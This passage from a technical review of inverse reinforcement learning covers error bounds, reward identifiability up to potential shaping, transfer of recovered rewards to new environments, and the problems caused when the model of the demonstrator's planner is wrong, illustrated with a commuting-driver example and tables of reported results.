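They also prove a lower bound on the error. For any estimator, any neighbourhood of weights, however small, and any large enough N, some demonstrator in that neighbourhood produces recordings from which the squared weight error is at least cτd/N with probability at least one half. The proof places at least 8^d weight vectors close together and shows that N recordings carry too little information to tell them apart. No method can therefore improve on the 1/N rate when transitions are deterministic and the class contains the demonstrator's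 reward. The constant c is only about 0.00015, so the bound does not determine how many recordings are actually needed. With random transitions, a gap remains between τd and d*.

### Reward changes with no weight in the error

A reward can be inaccurate even when its error in the theorem's measure is small. A change of weights ξ with Cξ = 0 adds nothing to the measured error, however large ξ is. These are exactly the changes that leave the distribution of trajectories the same: potential shaping, and changes to the reward at state-action pairs that no soft-optimal policy reaches. The set of such changes is the same for every w, so the measure cannot detect them whatever the true weights are.

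The curvature condition excludes features that allow such changes. The driver's two features fail it, as we saw earlier. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the theorem still works if one projects the weights onto the directions that affect behaviour, which for the driver are the multiples of (0.327, −0.9). Projection changes what her five recorded mornings imply at τ = 0.1:

| Ring-road morning | Jam weight, unprojected | Jam weight, projected | Side-street weight, projected | Predicted use of side streets, projected |
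|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step jam | +0.66 | −0.041 | +0.113 | 76% |
| Clear | −0.88 | −0.055 | +0.151 | 82% |

Whether she seems to like jams no longer depends on one morning's traffic. But the sign of that preference now comes from the projection, which also makes her seem to enjoy side streets.

Other changes count, but very little, because the measure weights each state by how often the policy visits it. If a junction appears on one trip in a thousand, a mistake about her preferences there counts a thousandth as much as the same mistake at a junction that appears on every trip, and 1,000 recordings have a 37% chance of missing it. This weighting is why the theorem doesn't need to assume that the recordings cover every state. The measure is good for imitation in the same environment, but it gives little protection to a planner who will use that rare junction every day.

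### Comparison with behavioural cloning

The error of behavioural cloning falls with the number of demonstrations at the same rate as that of inverse reinforcement learning, even though the inverse method can also plan and simulate in the environment, while cloning has only the recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra on cloning by maximum likelihood, which measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions, Σ(√p − √q)². This distance is never larger than the KL divergence. If the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and isn't too complex, the squared distance falls as 1/N. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalisation, it falls as d/N, like the KL divergence in the deterministic inverse problem.

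Which method needs fewer demonstrations depends on whether the demonstrator's reward or policy can be described with fewer parameters. The taxi drivers' reward had 22 weights, while a table of choice probabilities for one destination has roughly 600,000 free entries. If d/N described both methods, cloning the table would take about 27,000 times as many recordings for the same accuracy. Cloning a policy with a few well-chosen features could close that gap. A demonstrator who follows a simple rule that no reward in the class explains is easier to clone, because the inverse method would have a realisability error that more data can't remove.

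The inverse method has a further advantage if we only want the learner to earn as much reward as the demonstrator and her true reward function lies in the class, because matching her feature expectation is then enough. This comparison leaves out the computation needed for planning, which cloning avoids.

### The least-squares reward

The 2026 theorem estimates weights for given features. Belomestny and colleagues instead estimate a whole reward function. The inversion formula leaves V free, so they choose the V that minimises the average squared reward,

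E[ ( τ log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] )² ],

where the outer expectation is over the state-action pairs she visits in the long run. The minimiser is unique because the shaping term V(s) − γE[V(s′)] has a root-mean-square size of at least 1 − γ times that of V. Two different potentials can't produce the same reward.

In the one-state example with an 80/20 split and τ = 1, the rule gives rewards of 0.28 and −1.11. The gap is ln 4 as before, and the level is set by convention so that her average reward is zero. In the earlier two-state example, where the demonstrator tosses a coin between staying and moving, the least-squares reward is zero everywhere, even if her true reward is the shaped one with −9 for entering state 2 and 10 for leaving it. More demonstrations bring the estimate closer to zero rather than to her true reward.

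The estimate takes two steps: fit the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then find the best V. The second step is an orthogonal projection, which can't enlarge an error, so the accuracy of the reward depends on how well the learner knows log π_E. The data are one long recording of n steps. Successive steps are correlated, so the bound divides n by the mixing time m, roughly the number of steps the process needs to forget where it started. For a policy class of complexity D, which acts like a number of parameters, the squared reward error is of order

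τ² · ( misfit of the policy class + Dm/n ),

apart from logarithmic factors, including one that grows as the smallest probability in the class shrinks.

If the policy has no simple form, the rate is slower. Suppose the states fill a d-dimensional cube and the soft Q-function has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With a suitable class of neural networks, the squared error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)), again up to logarithms. For s = 2, the exponent is −2/3 in two dimensions and −2/7 in ten, so halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 11 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no estimator can have a better exponent, even if it knows the correct potential V in advance, so the difficulty is in learning the policy rather than choosing V.

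These rates assume that the learner can compute the projection exactly, which requires the transition law and the demonstrator's long-run distribution. Without them, the method approximates V with p basis functions and updates the coefficients from single recorded transitions, using a second independent recording of the same length. It updates two sets of coefficients at different speeds, so that the fast set stays nearly settled as the slow set changes. The error bound has four parts, which come from: estimating the policy, approximating with p functions, using the estimated policy inside the projection, and stopping after n updates. Each update uses up a recorded transition, so reducing the last part also requires more demonstrations. One part of the bound contains both 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9, and a factor that can grow quickly with p. The theorem shows that the method converges,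 but such large constants make it of little use for planning how much data to collect.

### Can one algorithm be both efficient and tractable?

With random transitions, the min-max loss is convex but can waste data, as the raffle shows. The likelihood uses the data better but need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with τ = 1. From state x, action a leads to state y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. In the second step, action a gives a reward of θ_x in state x and θ_y in state y, and b gives no reward. The data consist of one recording, in which b is taken first, leads to y, and is followed by a.

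| (θ_x, θ_y) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 |
| (−1, 3) | 1.64 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, yet its loss is higher than either of theirs. This can't happen with a convex function, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed in general to find the best fit. If only the starting state is random, the likelihood stays convex. A separate bound for the likelihood method holds for every N and gives a squared Hellinger distance of about d/N, up to a logarithm, when the class contains her reward. But the bound assumes that someone has found the best fit. When the class doesn't contain her reward, the bound also depends on the largest ratio between her trajectory probabilities and the model's, which can be infinite.

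Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and tractable under random transitions, even for small tables of states and actions. For very large N, a classical technique called the one-step estimator seems to offer an answer when the class contains her reward. It computes the min-max weights, then takes a single Newton step on the likelihood. Suppose that, in the raffle at τ = 1, she bought tickets 80% of the time but was unlucky and won only 0.7 tokens on average. The min-max weight is 0.85, which predicts purchases 70% of the time. One Newton step raises it to 1.32, which predicts 79%, and the likelihood is maximised at 1.39. The step requires only feature advantages under the min-max policy, which the learner can estimate by simulation. The method still lacks a guarantee for realistic numbers of demonstrations, where the min-max weights may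 be too far off for one step to correct.

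## Does the recovered reward still work when the environment changes?

The guarantees in the previous section do not bound errors that amount to potential shaping, but these errors can matter a great deal in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a recovered reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under each law, its soft-optimal policy is at most ε-suboptimal for the true reward. A reward that fits the demonstrator perfectly may still not be ε-transferable.

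### Why shaping stops being harmless

Adding V(s) − γV(s′) to the reward is safe under every transition law, as long as s′ is the state that actually comes next. But a reward r(s, a) has no entry for the next state, so it can only contain the average of V(s′) under the old law. Write PV for this average under the old law P, and P′V for the average under a new law P′. Then

V − γPV = (V − γP′V) + γ(P′ − P)V.

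The first part on the right is proper shaping for the new environment, so it does no harm. The second part acts as an extra reward that the demonstrator never had.

The driver's shaped reward penalised her at home for choosing a road, using a potential of 1.82 for the jam. When the city cuts the chance of a jam from 0.2 to 0.05, the extra reward for choosing the ring road is 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.2) × 1.82 = −0.246. A planner therefore still values the ring road at −0.327, although its true value is now −0.082, and keeps sending her down the side streets.

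### A reversed reward that fits two demonstrators

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where watching a second demonstrator in another environment hardly helps, even though a wrong reward then has to fit both demonstrators. The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The starting state is random, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. Both demonstrators get a reward of 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. The observer recovers the exact opposite, a reward of −1 in state 1.

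In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. Because her actions have no consequences, she chooses at random. She would do the same under the reversed reward, so her suboptimality under that reward is exactly zero. The true reward exceeds the reversed one by 2 in state 1 and equals it in state 0. Shaping with potentials of 4.5 for state 0 and 6.5 for state 1 produces this difference, because the average potential of the next state is always 5, or 4.5 after discounting by 0.9.

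In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β. The demonstrator prefers state 1, so in state 0 she takes action 0 slightly less than half the time, whereas the reversed reward predicts slightly more than half.

| β | Her use of action 0 in state 0 | Use predicted by the reversed reward | Her suboptimality under the reversed reward |
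|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 0.013 |
| 0.75 | 28.6% | 76.7% | 1.76 |

When β is small, minimising suboptimality gives an algorithm almost no basis for rejecting the reversed reward. At β = 0.01, the demonstrator's choices in state 0 are so close to a coin toss that the observer needs about 200,000 of them before the difference reaches two standard errors.

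In the third environment, state 1 is permanent. From state 0, action 0 stays there and action 1 moves to state 1. Someone with the true reward moves with probability 79% at each step, while a planner with the reversed reward moves with probability 4%. Starting from state 0, their expected returns under the true reward, including the entropy bonus, are 15.48 and 5.85. Starting from state 1, there is no loss, because neither of them can leave. The average loss is 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (Their printed definition of the third law has state 1 where it should have state 0. Taken literally, it would give a loss of only 1.14.)

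### What exact policies would reveal

When β is above zero, an observer who knew both policies exactly could rule out the reversed reward. Several results show when exact knowledge of the policies determines the reward up to a constant, which choices cannot reveal.

One option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The inversion formula must then give the same reward for every action in a state, so for any two actions a and b,

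τ log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = γ ( E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b] ).

These equations determine V up to a constant, and so also the reward, if the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank S − 1. This means the actions must lead to sufficiently different places. The driver fails this test because she has five states and only one choice, so the rank is 1 instead of 4. The assumption is also wrong for anyone who cares about the action itself, such as the effort it takes.

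Another option is to observe two people with the same reward and transition law but different discount factors. Cao and colleagues showed that this can separate immediate reward from future value. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) found in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it works under exactly the same rank condition as state-only rewards. But the observer must know both discount factors from some other source.

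A deadline can also make the reward recoverable from a single demonstrator. Suppose the task with two states and the actions "stay" and "move" lasts two steps, with nothing to gain afterwards. Her choice at the last step shows how much she prefers one action's immediate reward to the other's. Her choice at the first step also depends on which state she would rather be in for the last step. Together, the two choices determine her reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that don't change over time. Their result requires knowing her policy separately at each step.

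The most widely studied setting has two demonstrators with the same reward in different environments. Each policy determines the reward up to an unknown potential, V₁ or V₂, and both must give the same reward. Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the reward up to a constant unless some pair of non-constant potentials produces the same shaping term in both environments. Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into a rank test. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2S − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time.

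### Variables that nobody controls

Rolland and colleagues prove that any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather or a stock index, that evolves on its own will fail the test however many demonstrators there are. For example, if a sailor gets an extra reward whenever the wind blows from the north, her choices won't show it, because she can't change the wind.

For the same reason, the missing information may not matter. A planner can ignore her taste for north winds as long as nobody controls the wind in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues also show that every reward that fits the first two demonstrators works in a particular third environment if and only if watching a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

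Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 cells with four wind directions. Once they had four demonstrators with different wind patterns, adding more gave no further information. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but it gave the right policy under a new wind pattern. The result was similar for a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, yet rewards learned at two levels of volatility transferred to a much higher one. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the demonstrations determined it exactly.

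### Why a rank test is too fragile

All these results assume exact policies. With finite data, it matters how far the matrix is from failing the test. If the driver has penalties of 1 and 0.2 and τ = 0.106, she takes the side streets on 80% of mornings. After the city widens the ring road, she takes them on 28%. Subtracting the equations for the two periods removes the side-street penalty and leaves

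(0.327 − 0.082) × (jam penalty) = τ × (difference in log-odds),

which gives a jam penalty of 1. If the observer mistakes the first share for 81%, the estimate becomes 1.03. Now suppose the roadworks had only reduced the chance of a jam from 0.20 to 0.19. The two equations are still independent, but the coefficient of the jam penalty falls from 0.245 to 0.016, and the same mistake raises the estimate to 1.41.

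Cao and colleagues had already noted that the stability of their result depends on how well conditioned the equations are. Rolland and colleagues gave a version of the test for estimated transition laws, which checks whether the second-smallest singular value of the matrix exceeds a threshold set by the estimation error. The threshold guards against passing the test by accident, but the test doesn't measure how much a small error in the policies will reduce performance in a new environment.

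### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a principal angle instead of the rank. For a transition law P, the shaping terms V − γPV form an S-dimensional subspace of reward space, and principal angles measure the tilt between two such subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

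The first principal angle between the subspaces of two transition laws is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, is zero exactly when the subspaces share another direction, which is when the rank test fails. So θ₂ shows whether the environments pass the rank test and how narrowly.

In the two-state example, each subspace is a line once constants are set aside, and θ₂ is the angle between the two lines. Between the first two environments, this angle is 0.4° at β = 0.01, 3.8° at β = 0.1 and 36° at β = 0.75. Between the first and third environments, it is 49°. The true and reversed rewards are 2 apart after subtracting the best constant, and their difference lies along the first environment's line. Shaping in the third environment can remove only part of that difference, leaving a distance of 2 sin 49° = 1.51.

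These angles can be very different from what the environments' apparent similarity suggests. At β = 0, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, yet the angle is zero. The demonstrator's actions have no effect in either environment, so both are equally uninformative.

### Two transfer theorems

The theorems rest on a lemma that relates suboptimality to the distance between rewards. Let d be the smallest distance that shaping can achieve between two rewards r and r′ under a given transition law. The suboptimality under r′ of the soft-optimal policy for r is then between σd²/2 and d²/(2η), where σ and η are positive constants that depend on the problem.

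Theorem 3.10 concerns two demonstrators who are each at most ε̂-suboptimal under the recovered reward. By the lower half of the lemma, the recovered reward is within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one in each environment, up to shaping. Each environment therefore confines it to a strip around the true reward, and the reward has to lie where the two strips cross. If they cross at a small angle, the overlap is long and thin, and its far corners are √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward. The upper half of the lemma converts this distance into a loss in the new environment. The reward is then ε-transferable to every transition law, with

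ε = ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) ).

The angle multiplies the error by only 2 when the environments are perpendicular, but by about 900 in the two-state example at β = 0.1 and about 98,000 at β = 0.01.

The constants η and σ make matters much worse. Let L = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, R the largest reward in the class, D the largest distance between two rewards in it, and ν the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. For ordinary entropy, the theorem becomes

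ε = ε̂ × 2L² D S A^(2+L) exp(2RL/τ) / ( ν² τ sin²(θ₂/2) ).

The exponential comes from actions that the demonstrator almost never takes. If an action can lower her reward by up to 2R per step for L steps, a soft-optimal policy may take it with a probability of about exp(−2RL/τ). Even a large error in the reward for such an action barely affects her suboptimality, so a good fit constrains that reward very little. A longer horizon or a lower temperature makes these actions even rarer. But in a new environment, the planner may have to rely on their rewards.

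With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, τ = 1, rewards between −1 and 1 and perpendicular environments, the factor is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸. Tsallis entropy, an alternative regulariser under which bad actions don't become exponentially rare, reduces it to about 3.5 × 10¹². No realistic number of demonstrations could make ε̂ small enough to offset either factor. But the theorem covers the worst case, and the example is much less demanding. At β = 0.75, distinguishing a suboptimality of 1.76 from zero is enough to rule out the reversed reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open when the constants can be improved.

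Theorem 3.11 covers a single demonstrator and a target environment close to hers. It uses the largest principal angle, θ_max, between the two transition laws and guarantees a loss of at most

(2/η) × max( 2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max ).

More demonstrations reduce the first term in the maximum but not the second, which comes from shaping that can't be detected in the demonstrator's environment. If the laws differ only slightly, θ_max is small, so some transfer is guaranteed even from one environment. But the guarantee can be limited to tiny differences. With the same two-state constants, and values scaled by 1 − γ as in the theorem, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an angle below 0.1°, even with a perfect fit.

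### Tests in a windy grid

In the same paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a 6 by 6 grid with four actions. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and each wind pushed the demonstrator one extra cell with probability β. The true reward was +1 or −1 at ten random state-action pairs and zero elsewhere. They varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of 100-step recordings per demonstrator from 10³ to 10⁶. They then planned with the recovered rewards in two new environments, one with a strong south wind and one with no wind, where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before.

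As stronger wind increased the second principal angle, the recovered reward came closer to the true one and transferred better. More demonstrations also brought it closer. The angle had a larger effect in the environment with changed actions. When the angle was small, the recovered reward depended heavily on the algorithm's random initial reward, as one would expect if the data provide little information about some directions.

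A million recordings contain 100 million steps, which is a striking number for a reward with only 144 entries. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the large number of recordings to overfitting, because the algorithm matches the recorded visits to every state-action pair separately. They suggest using fewer features.

### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

A learner that can choose the environments may need far fewer recordings. In a robotics laboratory, for instance, changing the weight of an object is easier than having a skilled operator demonstrate the task again. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that picks one environment from a fixed list in each round and then receives m recordings from the demonstrator there. They assume that rewards are linear in known features and that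 tasks have a fixed number of steps.

The selection rule uses the curvature matrix from the previous section, which shows how strongly each change of weights affects the demonstrator's choices. Let C_P be this matrix for environment P, and let C be the sum of the matrices for all rounds so far. The information gain of P is

g(P) = max over v of (vᵀ C_P v) / (vᵀ C v),

where v ranges over the directions that some round has already covered. The gain is large if P is informative about a combination of weights that earlier rounds have left uncertain. Such an environment is also where the current reward is most likely to fail, because the policy there depends on those weights. The learner picks the environment with the largest gain.

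Suppose the driver's city has ten possible road layouts, nine with the same chance of a jam and one with a different chance. Each kind of layout gives one equation for her two penalties. If the observer has watched her for *a* rounds in the common kind and *b* rounds in the odd one, the gains are 1/*a* and 1/*b*, so the rule alternates between the two kinds. Over 100 rounds, it uses the odd layout 50 times, whereas taking the layouts in turn would use it only 10 times.

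The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so it has to use its current estimate. The algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up that goes through the environments in turn until the estimate is reliable. After n rounds, if the warm-up took at most half of them and m isn't too large, the worst suboptimality over the listed environments is at most of order

d* d_U / (nm),

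up to logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments reveal between them, and d* is an effective dimension like the one in the previous section. The error thus falls in proportion to the total number of recordings, and a longer list of environments only lengthens the warm-up. For taking the environments in turn throughout, the analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U.

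This bound has no factor exponential in the horizon, but it still depends on rare actions. The warm-up must collect enough information in the least-informed direction, and a direction that affects only very rare choices provides almost none. The required amount of information also grows with the fourth power of the number of steps. Villin and colleagues say that the warm-up length can't be computed in practice, and they set it to a third of the rounds in their experiments.

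For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term that doesn't shrink with more recordings. This term measures how much the new environment depends on directions that none of the listed environments reveals. If all ten of the driver's layouts had the same chance of a jam, recording more mornings would never separate her two penalties, and a layout with a different chance could expose the error. Only a better list of environments can reduce this bias.

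Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner was trained on ten environments and 100 recordings, then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst suboptimality in the new environments, multiplied by 100. In the first training set, all the environments differ from one another by a similar amount, while in the second, some are nearly interchangeable and others are unusual.

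| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helps most when the training set is uneven. The last two rows count against the idea that a reward transfers better than a policy, because with only one training environment, planning with the learned reward did worse in the new environments than copying the demonstrator's actions.

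In a second test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes with 49 cells, each with the same three goals. Active choice without a warm-up was as accurate after 20 recordings as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. The theorem covers only the version with a warm-up, which caught up after about 60 recordings. The learner often picked mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind she wanders at random, which shows that she is indifferent between all the cells she can reach.

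### One source and one target

Often the observer can't choose the environments. They may have recordings from a test track, for example, but need a policy for a city. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using fixed data from both environments. The source data come from a soft-optimal demonstrator, while the target data only have to show how the target environment responds to actions. Hao et al. select one reward from the equivalence class by fixing its average in each state under a known "anchor" policy, as in the normalisation methods described earlier.

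Their guarantee requires a coverage condition. For every state-action pair, the share of discounted time that the best target policy spends there must be at most a constant multiple of the pair's share of the source data. This constant multiplies part of the error bound. If the best route through the city spends 10% of its time at a kind of junction that makes up 0.1% of the test-track data, the constant is at least 100. If the test track has no such junction, there is no guarantee. The target data must also cover the best target policy. Villin and colleagues don't need a coverage condition, because their bias term includes anything that can't be learned from their environments.

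Under these conditions, the bound on the loss from using the estimated policy shrinks as the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many transitions from both environments. The bound also grows as the target temperature falls or as the best policy's least likely action becomes less likely.

Hao and colleagues compare two ways of using the data. The first estimates the reward and then plans with it, so any error left over from fitting the source data passes directly into the target reward. The second, their "coupled" method, solves the equations for both environments together. It uses the amount by which the source equations fail to hold to correct the target equations, which cancels the effect of small fitting errors but not of errors in the estimated transition laws.

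They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest target temperature, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error in the target values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss from following the resulting policy barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.168. A policy depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state, so an error that shifts all of those values by the same amount does not change the treatment chosen.

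The experiment used "no treatment" as the anchor. In a real hospital, someone would have to know the reward of leaving a patient untreated in each state. A wrong value could lead to a poor plan in the new environment, as the wrong anchor did for the driver.

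## What if the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes?

If no reward in the class makes the demonstrator soft-optimal, the convergence guarantees still ensure the best fit that the class allows, and the realisability error measures the remaining misfit. The guarantees don't ensure that the best-fitting reward is close to her true one, because a reward can fit her behaviour perfectly and still be wrong.

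Suppose the driver's penalties are 1 for a step in a jam and 0.5 for a step on side streets, with τ = 0.1, but she wrongly believes that the ring road jams on 40% of mornings instead of 20%. She expects a penalty of 0.65 on the ring road and 0.45 on the side streets, so she takes the side streets on 89% of mornings. An observer who knows her side-street penalty and uses the true chance of a jam can fit this behaviour exactly with a jam penalty of 2, so the realisability error is zero. Under her true reward, however, the expected penalty on the ring road is only 0.33, and her suboptimality is 0.099. A navigation system that planned with the learned reward would make the same mistake and take the side streets every morning.

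### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward without an assumption about the planner.

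The one-state demonstrator who takes the first of two actions 80% of the time could prefer either action. If she is a noisy maximiser with τ = 1, the first action's reward is higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If she is a noisy minimiser, who takes worse actions more often, the second action's reward is higher by the same amount. Both models predict her choice frequencies exactly, but an assistant acting for her should always take the first action if she is a maximiser and always the second if she is a minimiser.

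Observing the demonstrator in several environments can resolve the shaping ambiguity, but it can't show whether she is maximising R or minimising −R, because the two produce the same behaviour under every transition law.

If the demonstrator's behaviour rules out neither R nor −R, an assistant could lose a lot whichever policy it follows. The policy's shortfall from the optimum under R plus its shortfall under −R equals the difference between the best and worst values attainable under R. Under at least one of the two rewards, the policy's shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

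Preferring the simplest explanation of the demonstrations doesn't settle the sign of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Adding two minus signs to the program for a noisy maximiser with reward R gives a program for a noisy minimiser with reward −R, which behaves identically.

It also favours explanations that nobody would accept. Any program that produces a planner and a matching reward can produce the policy too, by applying one to the other. A few more lines then turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example:

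- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

No explanation that fits can be much shorter than these. Lazzati and Metelli's centroid assigns the same reward as the second pair in the states a deterministic demonstrator visits.

How many lines count as "a few" depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like changing a sign, have short programs. They also conjecture that any sensible account of a human being is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger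 for chocolate than for wine. The problem with the sign doesn't depend on this conjecture.

### Assumptions that settle the sign

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. These concern what counts as reasonable behaviour, and they cannot be learned from any amount of observed behaviour. Soft-optimality is one such assumption. It rules out the noisy minimiser, but it also specifies the exact form of every mistake, which is much more than is needed to determine the sign of the reward.

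An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a poker hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. Her action is the same either way, but a program that computed her chances from the cards would look different from one that computed them from Bob's behaviour. The observer can use this difference only if they already know which parts of the program, or of a brain, represent the cards and which represent Bob.

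### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to weaken the assumptions about the demonstrator by learning the planner along with the reward. To show why a wrong assumption can mislead, they give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes only random mistakes can't tell that the student underestimated the work. One who assumes that the student overvalues the short term might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night.

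One approach assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This leaves the sign of the reward undetermined, so the method also assumes either that the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. A neural network represents the planner, and its structure imitates value iteration, the repeated application of the Bellman equations. If some rewards are known, the method first fits the network to those tasks, then holds it fixed and searches for the rewards that explain behaviour in the other tasks. If none are known, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

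The tests used random 14 by 14 grids and 8,000 recorded policies from each of twelve simulated demonstrators. Six acted without noise: an optimal agent, two agents who discount the future inconsistently, a short-sighted one, and two who overestimate or underestimate how reliably their moves succeed. The other six used the same planning rules but chose actions using a softmax. The table gives the reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged within each group.

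| Planner used for inference | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on a noisily optimal agent | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learned by starting from an optimal agent | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact soft value iteration | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

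Learning the planner does better on average than assuming that the demonstrator is optimal or noisily optimal, but most of the advantage comes from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator is noisy. For demonstrators without noise, the learned planners do no better than the network trained on an optimal agent. The clearest evidence that the method learns an actual bias comes from noisy agents who discount inconsistently. With known rewards, it scores about 99% on them, compared with about 76% when it assumes noisy optimality or learns without known rewards.

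Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. The table supports this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner scores about nine points more than any network. The exact planner does far worse for noisy demonstrators, so the conclusion seems too broad.

Their most informative result for the planner–reward argument comes from leaving out the initial training on an optimal agent. For the optimal demonstrator, this raised the method's accuracy at predicting actions in new grids from 64% to 72%. But the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, so accurate predictions were not evidence of an accurate reward.

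If the observer can't learn the planner, assuming the wrong one can make the inferred reward much less accurate. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct type of bias with inference that always assumes noisy optimality. The loss from wrongly assuming noisy optimality greatly exceeded the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. An observer who assumes that she saw both concludes that she values them about equally.

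The observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to evaluate the cheaper one, and a robot infers that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of what they want. Other mistakes about the options did much less harm.

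### Harmless and harmful errors

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which departures from a model of the demonstrator leave the inferred reward usable, given unlimited data. They apply two standards of usability to three such models. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

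| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Soft-optimal | Includes a wrong temperature, with no simple general description | Wrong temperature only |

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator applies a softmax to the ordinary optimal values, as if she would make no mistakes after the current step. The soft-optimal demonstrator of this report's main model accounts for her own future randomness, which can make her prefer a worse action. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, she takes the road shared by two of them twice as often as the separate road. At τ = 1, she would still favour the shared road if both of its routes were worse by 0.5. The soft-optimal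 model therefore has a weaker guarantee than the Boltzmann model when a demonstrator simply takes the best action most often.

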